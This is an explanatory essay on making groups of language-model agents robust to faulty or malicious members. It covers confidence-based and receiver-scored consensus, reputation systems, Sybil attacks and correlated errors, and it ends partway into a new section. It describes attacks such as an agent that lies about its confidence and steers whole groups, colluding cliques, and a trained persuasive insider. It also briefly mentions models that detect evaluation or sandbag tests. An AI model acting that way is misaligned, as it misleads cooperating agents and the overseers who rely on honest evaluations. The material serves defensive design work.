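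Another flaw is that the safety prompt defines confidence as how strongly the agent feels that it should answer the question. An agent that is certain it should refuse therefore reports a number near 0, and then copies any neighbor that is more willing to answer. The test could not expose this flaw because all ten questions were harmless, so the bias favored the correct response. With a mix of harmless and harmful requests, it would favor the least cautious agent in the group.

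### What the faulty agents did

The "malicious" agents, which ran GPT-3.5-turbo, followed the protocol and tried to answer correctly, so their errors were epistemic faults, meaning wrong judgments by compliant agents. A Byzantine agent could instead have chosen false answers that were convincing, or told different neighbors different things.

The six weaker agents were right well over half the time on arithmetic, even before any discussion. In the pilot, the average accuracy of all seven agents at that stage was between 63% and 71%, so about four and a half to five of them started with the right answer on average. If the strong agent had always been right and the other six always wrong, the average would have been one seventh, or 14%. A plain majority vote would often have succeeded too.

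The experiment used fixed answers in place of conventional agents, which made their test harsher because every malicious answer was wrong. The conventional group still survived three malicious agents out of seven in a complete graph, while the classical bound, n > 3f, allows only two. The experiment measured how often a vote gives the right answer, which requires a majority of right answers, whereas the bound concerns whether the non-faulty members agree when others send conflicting messages.

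The pilot's safety results are better evidence for the claim. Only 23% to 34% of the agents' first responses were right, so most of the group started out wrong. In the complete graph, average accuracy rose from 27% to 74% after discussion. Some of the weaker agents must have switched from the majority's answer to a minority's, which they would not have done if they had only counted votes.

The hidden-layer experiments also had a faulty majority in the full sense. They used two versions of the Llama model, with the newer one as the honest agent, and average accuracy before discussion was exactly one seventh in every arrangement. But Zheng and colleagues had selected the questions to separate strong models from weak ones. They also chose a further ten commonsense questions that the newer model got right and the older one got wrong. The results show that the probe can pick out the right answer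 in such cases, but give little evidence of how often such cases arise.

### Why one correct agent can be enough

A probe that has learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones can partly check answers. This ability explains the results better than general skepticism in language models does, and it also explains why the results don't contradict the classical theorem.

Suppose agents are asked which two prime numbers multiply to 8,051. Six give false factors and one answers 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and confirm the result, so every compliant agent that receives this answer can accept it and ignore the other six. The number of faulty agents doesn't matter as long as the correct answer reaches the compliant ones.

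The generals have no such check, and the impossibility proof for their problem relies on two situations that look the same to a lieutenant but require different actions. The proof does not apply to the factoring problem, where the same question always has the same correct answer because the answer depends only on a number that everybody knows.

Signatures also got around that proof by letting every lieutenant check who had written an order. An answer checker extends this kind of check to the content of a message.

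Agreement also requires that only one answer can pass the check. Suppose two different repairs to a program both pass all its tests. A faulty agent can send one repair to the first reviewer and the other to the second. Each reviewer then accepts a different repair. To settle on one, the reviewers need a consensus protocol, and the classical bounds apply again.

The number of faulty agents matters again if the checker makes mistakes. If a checker wrongly passes 15% of false answers and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of six different false answers 62% of the time. The arithmetic probes had about this error rate, yet the hidden-layer version made no mistakes. One reason may be that it only had to score the right answer higher than the wrong ones, which is easier than judging each answer alone. Another may be that the six faulty agents were copies of one model running with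 almost no randomness. They probably gave the same wrong answer, so the probe had one false answer to reject instead of six.

### When one agent lies about its confidence

In CP-WBFT, each agent sends a confidence score with its answer, and the receivers accept the score without checking it. An agent that reports 1.0 for a false answer outranks every agent that reports a lower score. In a complete graph, those agents all copy the false answer, so a single lying agent can control a group of any size.

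The hidden-layer version has the same weakness if each agent runs on its owner's machine, because the agent's neighbors receive only the number and cannot inspect the layers that produced it. It is safer if one trusted operator runs all the models and reads the layers directly, but then the group depends on that operator.

Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT against an agent that always claimed full confidence. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the other agents averaged between 62% and 78% accuracy before discussion. After discussion in a complete graph, every agent was wrong on every problem.

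The proposed alternative is receiver-side scoring, in which each agent judges for itself the messages it receives and ignores how confident the senders claim to be. Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the protocol built on this, adapts an older method for getting a group of machines to agree on a number.

### Trimming extreme numbers

Control engineers call the older method mean-subsequence-reduced filtering. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, describe a version for networks in which each machine hears only from its neighbors, at most F of which misbehave. In each round, a machine does the following:

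1. It collects its neighbors' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

With F = 1, a machine at 50 whose neighbors report 48, 52, 55 and 1,000 discards both the false 1,000 and the honest 48, because it cannot tell which is false. If it weights the remaining values equally, it moves to the average of 50, 52 and 55, which is about 52.3.

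This keeps every well-behaved machine within the range of values that the well-behaved machines started with. A value above that range could survive only if at least F other neighbors reported values at least as high. Those neighbors and the one that sent the value would all have to be misbehaving, which makes at least F + 1, and the method assumes at most F.

The rule does not check whether a value is true, so if all the well-behaved temperature sensors read two degrees too high, they will agree on a temperature that is two degrees too high. The rule also depends on values having an order that makes a middle value a safe compromise. Answers to a mathematics problem have no such order, so 40 is not a safe compromise between 35 and 45.

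### Self-Anchored Consensus step by step

SAC puts the answers in order by scoring them. At the start, each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1. It then repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds, six in the experiments:

1. **Broadcast.** The agent sends its current answer to its neighbors.
2. **Score.** The agent's own model scores each answer it has received. The prompt instructs the model to solve the problem independently first, then to compare.
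3. **Filter.** The agent looks at the neighbors whose answers scored below its own and discards the lowest-scoring of them, up to F.
4. **Refine.** The model sees its current answer and the remaining ones with their scores, and either keeps its answer or changes it. It then scores the result.

Suppose F = 1, and an agent scores its own answer 0.6 and its neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Two of those answers score below its own, but it may discard only one, so it discards the one scored 0.1. An agent that scored its own answer 0.05 would keep all three. The agent's score for its own answer is the "anchor" in the name, and an agent that rates its own answer highly filters more.

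Numerical trimming removes extreme values at both ends, while SAC removes only low scores. A false answer that looks convincing gets a high score, so SAC keeps it. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the receiving agent's own model assigns those scores. If the model gives a true answer 0.3 and a false one 0.9, the proof still holds, but the agent keeps the false answer.

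The scoring also takes many model calls. Each agent calls its model once at the start and twice in every round, so seven agents make 7 × 13 = 91 calls over six rounds for a single question.

### Which agents need to talk to each other

Discarding messages can stop information from flowing between parts of the group. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with nine machines and F = 2. The machines form two clusters, one of four and one of five. Machines in the same cluster are all linked to each other, but none has more than two neighbors in the other cluster. Each cluster starts with its own value. Every machine discards the other cluster's values as extreme, so the two clusters never converge, even though no machine is faulty. The network is well connected by the usual measure, since removing any four machines leaves the rest connected.

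LeBlanc and colleagues use a stricter measure, robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbors outside that group. SAC requires r = F + 1, so in any two separate groups, at least one member hears from more outsiders than it can discard.

Suppose F = 1, so the network has to be 2-robust, and four agents form a ring in which A and C each talk to B and D. A and B believe the answer is 40, C and D have the correct answer, 35, and each agent scores the opposing answer below its own. A discards D's message and B discards C's, while C discards B's and D discards A's. Each agent is left with only the message from the neighbor that agrees with it, so no agent changes its answer. The ring is not 2-robust because, when it is split into A and B on one side and C and D on the other, no agent has two neighbors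 on the opposite side.

Adding a link between A and C makes the network 2-robust, because every agent has at least two neighbors and, however the four split into two pairs, at least one agent has two neighbors in the other pair. A now receives 35 from both C and D and can discard only one of them, so the right answer reaches its model. If A recognizes that answer and switches, B receives 35 from both of its neighbors in the next round and must consider it too.

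The new link carries false answers too. C now hears the wrong answer, 40, from both A and B. Because F = 1 allows for only one wrong neighbor, C can discard only one of those messages. The network ensures that answers spread between agents, but whether C keeps its correct answer depends on its judgment.

Lee and colleagues show that in an (F + 1)-robust network, after every agent has cut up to F incoming links, some agent can still reach all the others, but that agent may be unreliable. If agents cut links only from Byzantine neighbors, the reliable agents stay connected to one another. A poor scorer might instead remove F reliable neighbors and keep F Byzantine ones. Guaranteeing a path between reliable agents even in that case would require a (2F + 1)-robust network. According to *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012), numerical trimming, which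 can discard up to 2F values, relies on this stronger condition.

A network of seven agents can be at most 4-robust, so it can meet SAC's condition only for F up to 3, where F includes both adversaries and compliant agents that answer wrongly. In general, a complete graph meets the condition only when n is at least 2F + 1. SAC's theory therefore allows more faults than the classical bound, but it does not cover a faulty majority in a complete graph.

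### How the two methods compare

Most of Lee and colleagues' experiments used seven agents: four with a stronger model, two with a weaker one, and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. They set F to 3 to cover the adversary and both weaker agents. On HMMT-25, another set of competition problems, they used four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries. The ranges in the table cover the different networks they tried.

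| Test | Change in average accuracy, SAC | Change in average accuracy, CP-WBFT | Majority of compliant agents right, SAC | Majority of compliant agents right, CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo) | +0.4 to +3.0 points | −17.5 to −8.7 | 78–79% | 38–49% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions (GPT-5, GPT-4o) | −2.8 to 0.0 | −54.7 to −32.4 | 77–83% | 17–27% |
| MATH-500 (small Qwen models) | +5.4 to +6.5 | −11.1 to −2.8 | 73–75% | 47–50% |
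| Five commonsense benchmarks (small Qwen models) | +1.1 to +2.0 | −12.0 to −7.0 | 55–56% | 38–39% |
| AIME 2025 (small Qwen models) | −2.8 to −1.0 | −61.9 to −39.5 | 77–83% | 0% |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −3.8 | −51.4 | 93.3% | 10% |

Ignoring the senders' claims clearly removes the weakness in CP-WBFT, but the agents may not gain much from talking to each other. Under SAC, average accuracy never rose by more than 6.5 points, and it fell on both sets of competition problems. On AIME 2025, the weaker agents improved, while the stronger ones fell from 74–78% to 67–70%.

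The HMMT-25 result is less impressive than it looks, because all four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had every problem right before any discussion. These were four of the seven agents, so a majority vote on the first answers would have scored 100%. Six rounds of SAC reduced this to 93.3%. A vote on the first answers might well have matched SAC's result on AIME 2025 too, since each compliant agent was usually right by itself and wrong answers to such problems tend to differ.

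Any agent that read the adversary's messages could also catch it easily. It sent everybody the same answer, which a weak model had written to an unrelated question. Its only means of misleading the other agents was the false confidence score, which SAC ignores by design. A more capable attacker would try to write false answers that score well. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained an insider to do something similar in debates with three other agents, and it cut their accuracy from 68% to 37% under SAC and to 32% under CP-WBFT.

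Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven and nine agents, and only on questions with a definite correct answer. They point out that SAC depends on the agents' own ability. An overconfident agent may give its neighbors' correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong answer.

The same problem can affect the whole group. The receiver scores an answer by solving the task again with its own model. If the sender and receiver use the same model, or models that tend to make the same mistakes, the receiver may reach the same false answer and score it highly. Receiver-side scoring prevents a sender from vouching for itself, but it does not make the receiver's judgment independent of the sender's.

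A check that does not rely on a language model avoids this. The software reviewers could have their wrappers run the program's tests on every proposed change and reject any change that fails, however many agents supported it. If the tests are deterministic, all non-faulty wrappers would get the same result. But tests cover only what their writers thought to test. For the access request in He and Yu's example, the reviewers would need a test for whether the change breaks the system's isolation. Without one, they would again have to rely on their own judgment.

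## The case for weighting agents by their record

Reviewers who cannot test whether a software change is safe may still find out later, when the system fails or keeps working. They can then record which agents judged correctly. Supporters of reputation systems would use this record to weight each agent's next vote, instead of counting all votes equally.

File-sharing networks faced this problem around 2000. On networks such as Gnutella, strangers' computers, called peers, downloaded files directly from each other. Nobody was in charge, and malicious peers answered almost any search with a fake file, which the downloader discovered only on opening it. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) argues that identifying malicious peers is better than identifying fake files, because a malicious peer can produce any number of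 fakes. At the time, eBay already let buyers and sellers rate each other, but it kept the ratings on its own server, while EigenTrust was designed to work without a central server.

### How EigenTrust calculates trust

Each peer rates its own downloads. Peer i's local trust in peer j is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

sᵢⱼ = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j).

Peer i then sets any negative values to zero and divides each value by the total:

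cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

Every peer has one unit of trust to share out, so a malicious peer cannot boost an accomplice by giving it an enormous score. The drawback is that a peer with a bad record gets a score of zero, the same as a stranger.

Most peers have dealt with only a few others, so peer i also asks the peers it trusts for their scores, and gives more weight to scores from peers it trusts more. Its trust in peer k is then Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ. Peer i can also ask the peers that those peers trust, and so on. If C is the matrix of all the values cᵢⱼ, each further step multiplies peer i's list of scores by Cᵀ, the transpose of C. Under mild conditions, every peer ends up with the same list. This list is an eigenvector of Cᵀ, hence the algorithm's name.

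The full algorithm adds pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. It repeats the step

t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

until the scores t stop changing. The list p divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers and gives everyone else zero, and the constant a, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence they have.

Suppose there are three peers, X, Y and Z, and only X is pre-trusted.

| Downloader | Satisfactory minus unsatisfactory downloads | Share of trust |
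|---|---|---|
| X | Y: 9 − 1 = 8; Z: 3 − 1 = 2 | Y 0.8, Z 0.2 |
| Y | X: 6 − 0 = 6; Z: 1 − 4 = −3 | X 1, Z 0 |
| Z | X: 4 − 0 = 4; Y: 4 − 0 = 4 | X 0.5, Y 0.5 |

With a = 0.2 and equal starting scores, X's score after the first round is 0.8 × (0.333 + 0.167) + 0.2 = 0.6, because X receives all of Y's trust and half of Z's.

| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
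| 1 | 0.600 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.405 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.358 | 0.080 |
| Final value | 0.536 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

Z gets a low score because Y gives it no trust and X gives it only a little. The scores settle quickly in large networks too. In a simulation with 1,000 peers, they barely changed after ten rounds.

### Why some peers need trust from the start

Now suppose Z sets up an accomplice, W, and the two rate only each other. Without pre-trusted peers (a = 0), X still passes a fifth of its trust to Z in every round, and none of it comes back. Z and W eventually hold all the trust in the network, although W has never given anyone a file.

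With a = 0.2 and X pre-trusted, the final scores are 0.410 for X, 0.262 for Y, 0.182 for Z and 0.146 for W. The clique now holds about a third of the trust. In general, let T be the clique's total score and L the trust that outsiders' ratings direct to it in each round. If no member is pre-trusted and the members rate only each other, then

T = (1 − a)(T + L), so T = L(1 − a)/a.

The clique holds four times what outsiders give it when a = 0.2, and nine times when a = 0.1. Adding fake members raises T only if outsiders trust them. But members still gain from forming a clique, since Z more than doubled its score, from 0.086 to 0.182, by teaming up with a single fake peer.

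If a pre-trusted peer joins the clique, this limit no longer holds. Kamvar and colleagues therefore recommend choosing very few pre-trusted peers.

Peers could also lie about their own scores, so EigenTrust has several other peers calculate each score and settles differences by majority vote. A group of language-model agents could instead have their wrappers agree on a list of ratings through a protocol like PBFT, and then run the same calculation on it. This would avoid the weakness in Luo and colleagues' design, where the leader sets the weights, but agents could still submit dishonest ratings.

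### What the simulations found

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks, most of them with about 60 good peers and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers connected to the ten best-connected members to receive as many searches as possible. Good peers mistakenly sent a fake file 5% of the time.

Downloaders chose among the peers that had the file, with probability proportional to each peer's trust score. They reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could build a record. When downloaders always chose the peer with the highest score, one peer ended up serving almost everyone.

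| Strategy of the malicious peers | Malicious share of peers | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Upload only fakes, without coordinating | Up to 70% | About 10% of downloads were fake |
| Upload only fakes and give each other high ratings | 40% | About 10% were fake, against 87% without EigenTrust |
| Rate each other highly, but upload some authentic files | 27% | At worst 28% were fake, when half of their uploads were authentic |
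| Split into spies, who upload authentic files and pass on their trust, and accomplices, who upload fakes | 39% | About 5,000 fake downloads for every 500 authentic uploads |

Spies were the most efficient attackers. Peers that uploaded both real and fake files themselves caused only about 2,500 fake downloads with the same 500 authentic uploads. Spies exploit EigenTrust's assumption that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings.

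These results come from simulations of four strategies in small networks, so they do not establish a tolerance bound like the classical condition n > 3f, which covers every strategy that f Byzantine participants could adopt. The simulations also assumed that peers calculated the scores correctly. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a collective with more than 40% of the peers could distort the calculation, so the results with larger shares of malicious peers depend on that assumption.

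The EigenTrust paper also describes an attack that the algorithm does not stop, in which a peer sends a virus once in every hundred uploads and otherwise sends the authentic file. This mattered less on networks that mostly carried music, but if an agent reviews software, one malicious approval in a hundred could be disastrous.

Some reputation systems have proven guarantees. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. In the worst case, the loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users. This limits the total harm from bad users but does not ensure that any particular decision is right.

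### Turning a record into a probability

EigenTrust scores always add up to 1, so they show which peers the other peers trust most but not whether any of them are good. A group that weights votes needs an estimate of how often each agent is right.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, provide one. An agent with r good outcomes and s bad ones gets the score

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

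This score is the expected chance of a good outcome next time if, before seeing any record, we consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10 = 0.8. A newcomer scores 0.5, and an agent with a single good outcome scores 0.67, whereas a simple success rate would give it 1. A partly good outcome counts toward both r and s, so a half-satisfactory job adds 0.5 to each.

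The system combines reports from several raters by adding up their values of r and s. It can also give less weight to reports from raters with poor reputations.

Suppose one of four software reviewers has 18 good outcomes and no bad ones, for a score of 0.95. The other three each have five good and three bad, for a score of 0.6. The first reviewer votes to reject a change and the others vote to merge it. If both options were equally likely to be right before the vote, and the reviewers make mistakes independently, the odds in favor of rejecting are

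(0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)³ ≈ 5.6,

or about 85%. With equal votes, the three weaker reviewers would have had the quorum they needed to merge.

Old records can mislead if an agent changes. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. Suppose an agent has 25 good outcomes in a row and then fails every time, perhaps because its operator has switched to a cheaper model. With λ = 1, which discounts nothing, its score is still 0.81 after five failures and falls below 0.5 only after 26. With λ = 0.9, the score is 0.56 after five failures and falls below 0.5 after seven.

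Forgetting also discards evidence about reliable agents, so with λ = 0.9, even an agent that never fails cannot score above 0.92.

### Fake and discarded identities

A record belongs to an identity, and on an open network identities may be very easy to create. In a Sybil attack, which Douceur analyzed in 2002, one party gains influence by creating many of them. The attack threatens simple voting as well as reputation systems. If anyone can join a group of reviewers, an attacker can add members until it controls more than a third of the group.

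One defense is to test whether each identity has its own computing power, storage or network connection, since a single machine with a hundred identities should struggle to pass a hundred tests. An attacker who can afford enough machines will still pass. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that Douceur proved such tests ineffective, and that researchers who still recommend them aim to discourage attacks, not prevent them.

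Sybils can also exploit EigenTrust's allowance for newcomers. An attacker creates thousands of peers, each of which sends one fake file and then disappears. These peers take over the 10% of downloads reserved for peers without a reputation, so honest newcomers rarely get a chance to build one. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making newcomers read distorted text from an image before they join, but that would do little to stop language-model agents that can read images.

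An agent with a bad record can also start again under a new name. In the beta system, three good outcomes and five bad ones give a score of 0.4, but a new identity starts at 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that no agent can change its identity.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can change their identity. A community can still cooperate if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members for a while. Anyone who cheats and returns under a new name then faces that treatment again, but honest newcomers face it too. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation in their model, in which many players meet at random, live for a limited time and occasionally make mistakes.

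Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybils. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats no member as special. An attacker can defeat any such function by copying the whole network, with a fake identity for each member and a fake rating for each real rating. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so the function must give the copy of the most trusted member the same score as the real one.

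A function that measures trust from a particular starting point can better resist fake identities. One such function treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity and scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it from the agent doing the assessment. All trust that reaches a fake identity must first pass through ratings that honest agents gave to the attacker's group, so creating more identities cannot raise any of their scores above the total capacity of those ratings.

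Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions of this asymmetric kind resist Sybils. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting the most profitable Sybil attacks. EigenTrust is also asymmetric because it singles out the pre-trusted peers, but Z still gained from its fake partner, so asymmetry alone is not enough to resist Sybils.

A company can largely avoid these problems among its own language-model agents by having an administrator issue their identities. On an open network, someone has to decide which agents to trust at the start.

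### Why agents might need reputations

The argument for agent reputations is strongest where one agent hires another that it cannot inspect. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, gives the example of an agent that reviews a contract and delegates part of the work to another agent from a public directory. The second agent runs on a cheaper model and mixes up which party must compensate the other. It returns a well-written but wrong summary, which the first agent copies into its report.

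In current protocols for connecting agents, an agent's public description lists its skills and how to request them, but has no field for how often its results are correct. Asking the agent how accurate it is does not help either, because language models are often overconfident and their operators have a reason to exaggerate.

Mittal compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then have less reason to sell, so the average quality falls and the price falls with it. Suppose half of the agents on a network are right 92% of the time and the other half 55%. Callers who cannot tell them apart should expect any one of them to be right 73.5% of the time. An operator that pays for a better model then gets no more work or money than one that does not, so it has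 no reason to keep paying.

A reputation system gives operators a reason to describe their agents' abilities honestly. Let g be what an operator gains by exaggerating its agent's ability, and c the cost of keeping up the exaggeration through tests and repeated dealings. Honesty is more profitable when c > g. Suppose exaggerating earns an extra $1 per task, and getting caught costs $20 of future business. If callers catch one bad answer in ten, the expected cost is $2, and exaggerating loses money. But if a new identity costs 50 cents, the operator can abandon the old one when caught, and the expected cost falls to 5 cents.

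This argument holds even if the model does not care about its reputation, because the operator chooses which model to run and bears the loss when customers leave.

Errors also add up when agents delegate to each other. Three agents in a row that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct final result only about 61% of the time, if their errors are independent and nobody catches them. Mittal also ran a simulation in which agents' average reliability fell to 55% without tests and reputation, and stayed near 92% when c was one and a half times g. The simulation used no language models, and Mittal chose the reliability figures in advance, so it illustrates the economic model but does not test whether that model describes real agents.

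*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes that a caller can delegate a mathematical proof or formally verified code to an agent it does not trust, because it can check the result automatically. For open-ended research, the caller needs either an agent it has good reason to trust or expensive oversight. An agent's record is therefore most valuable when nobody can check its answer on arrival, which is also when receiver-side scoring is weakest.

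Supporters of weighting agents by their record want callers to match their trust in an agent to its actual ability, and to be stricter when a mistake cannot be undone, as with a financial trade or a deleted database. A record gives callers evidence of that ability beyond the agent's own claims. It also lets them send routine work to one agent with a good record, which costs less than having four agents do every job.

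### Four assumptions behind the scores

The argument carries over from file sharing to language-model agents only under four assumptions:

- Somebody can eventually check whether an outcome was good.
- Agents keep the same identity long enough to build a record.
- An agent's past conduct is a guide to its future conduct.
- Raters make their mistakes separately.

Checking outcomes was easy in file sharing, since anyone who played a fake song noticed. A security flaw may go unnoticed for months, and then someone has to trace it to the right change. Reviewers usually don't find out whether a change they rejected would have been safe, so a reviewer that rejects everything may never get a bad mark. An agent can also earn a good record on easy tasks with quick answers and then use it to win trust on harder ones.

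The operator of a language-model agent can replace the underlying model without changing the agent's name, and the new model then inherits the old one's reputation. Mittal would discard the old evidence and test the agent again after each change of version. This approach works only if the operator reports the change or callers can detect it.

Even an unchanged agent may not behave consistently. The beta model, as ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out, assumes that each participant has a fixed probability of success. A forgetting factor helps with gradual change, but not with an agent that behaves well in order to be trusted and then cheats when the stakes are high. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other.

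Language models could do something similar without a human fraudster. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately performed worse on tests. An agent's test record may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior at work. Researchers have only begun to measure how well reputation scores predict the behavior of agents in networks.

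The assumption that raters make independent mistakes is harder to satisfy when the raters are also language models. A person who rates a good file as fake has little effect if a hundred others rate it correctly. But if a hundred raters run on the same model as the agent they are rating, they may all accept the same wrong answer, raising the agent's score each time it makes that mistake.

Shared mistakes distort the votes as well as the scores. Suppose three reviewers with scores of 0.8 vote to merge a change, and one with a score of 0.95 votes to reject it. If their errors are independent, the odds favor merging by 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%. If the three reviewers always make the same mistakes, their votes carry no more information than one, and the odds favor rejecting by 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%. The scores are the same in both cases, so the group cannot use them alone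 to tell which decision is more likely to be right.

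## The case that compliant agents fail together

On one view of agent groups, shared mistakes are a bigger danger than malicious agents. Access controls and isolated signing keys can keep many attackers out, but they don't stop seven compliant agents from all misreading the same software change. He and Yu list what such agents may have in common, including model weights, training data, prompts, tools and hosting provider. When several participants fail together from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

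The damage depends on whether the wrong agents give the same answer. Suppose seven agents must name the file that caused a crash, with a quorum of five, and five of them are wrong. If those five each blame a different file, no file reaches the quorum and the group makes no decision. If they all blame the same file, the group accepts a wrong answer with five valid signatures.

### Where independence enters

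The Byzantine fault tolerance theorem covers any f faulty participants out of n, provided n > 3f, even if they coordinate their lies and attack at the same time. It does not assume that participants fail independently, though people often describe it that way.

A designer relies on independence to argue that at most f participants will fail. Suppose each of four reviewers fails on 1% of changes, counting wrong judgments as failures. The group can tolerate one failure, and if the reviewers fail independently, two or more fail together on about 0.06% of changes, or one in 1,700. Under the same assumptions, a group of seven can tolerate two failures, and three or more fail together on only 0.003% of changes.

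If all the reviewers run the same model and every failure comes from a flaw in it, they all fail together on 1% of changes, whether there are four of them or 700. The theorem is still true, but the designer's estimate of f was wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for adding voters comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Karge (2026) sets out its assumptions in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*. Voters choose between two options, they decide independently, and each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is wrong more often than right, larger groups do worse.

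Take seven independent agents that are each wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least four of them are, which has probability

35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³ + 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 3.3%.

Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause that makes all seven agents wrong on the same 10% of questions. On the other 90%, each agent is wrong independently with probability 1/9. Each agent is still wrong 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% of the time, so testing the agents one by one would not reveal any difference. But the majority is now wrong about 10.4% of the time, because it is wrong on every question affected by the shared cause and on 0.4% of the rest.

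| Number of agents | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 10%. Going from seven agents to fifteen more than doubles the cost and lowers the error rate by less than half a percentage point.

### How many votes a group is worth

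A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example with the shared cause, two given agents are both wrong on 11.1% of questions, against 4% if they were independent, which gives ρ = (0.111 − 0.04)/0.16 ≈ 0.44. The seven agents are then worth 1.9 votes, and no number of such agents can be worth more than 1/ρ = 2.25.

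The formula describes the precision of an average of several estimates, and can mislead about majorities. If two groups have agents that are each wrong 20% of the time with ρ = 0.25, the formula gives both groups the same effective number of votes, which can never exceed four.

| Source of the errors | Majority wrong, 7 agents | Majority wrong, 101 agents | Limit for very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
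| Half of the questions are hard, and each agent independently gets 40% of those wrong and none of the others | 14.5% | 1% | 0% |
| A shared cause misleads every agent on 5.9% of questions, and each agent independently gets 15% of the others wrong | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Adding enough agents solves the problem in the group with hard questions, but not in the group with a shared cause. The average correlation cannot distinguish the two groups or show whether agents that are wrong choose the same wrong answer, which matters when there are more than two options.

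### Programs that separate people wrote

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate programmers write N versions of a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs and fail independently, they fail together once in a million.

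Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), suspected that people working alone still make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use the same textbooks but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out the faults the programs shared.

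Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further tests and compared its 241 outputs on each test with those of a well-tested reference program. Any difference or crash counted as a failure. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and the other four succeeded on more than 99%. Yet on some tests, eight programs failed at once. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, the chance of even one such test in the whole experiment would have been less than one in ten billion.

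Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, quotes their conclusion that the data are inconsistent with independence at the 99% confidence level. The students had not copied from each other, but they named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

The experiment used students and a single task, and 240 of the 241 outputs were intermediate results. Supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had made inaccurate statements about the work. Voting can still help when failures are dependent, since two correct versions can outvote a third that fails by itself, but a designer cannot multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

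The assumption that failures are independent is also hard to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify it at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. To be 95% confident that two programs fail together less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without a joint failure and has to know the correct output for each. For agents that review software changes, somebody would have to check about three million decisions.

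Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with the idea. If one model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to treat them as independent than there is for programs by 27 different students.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

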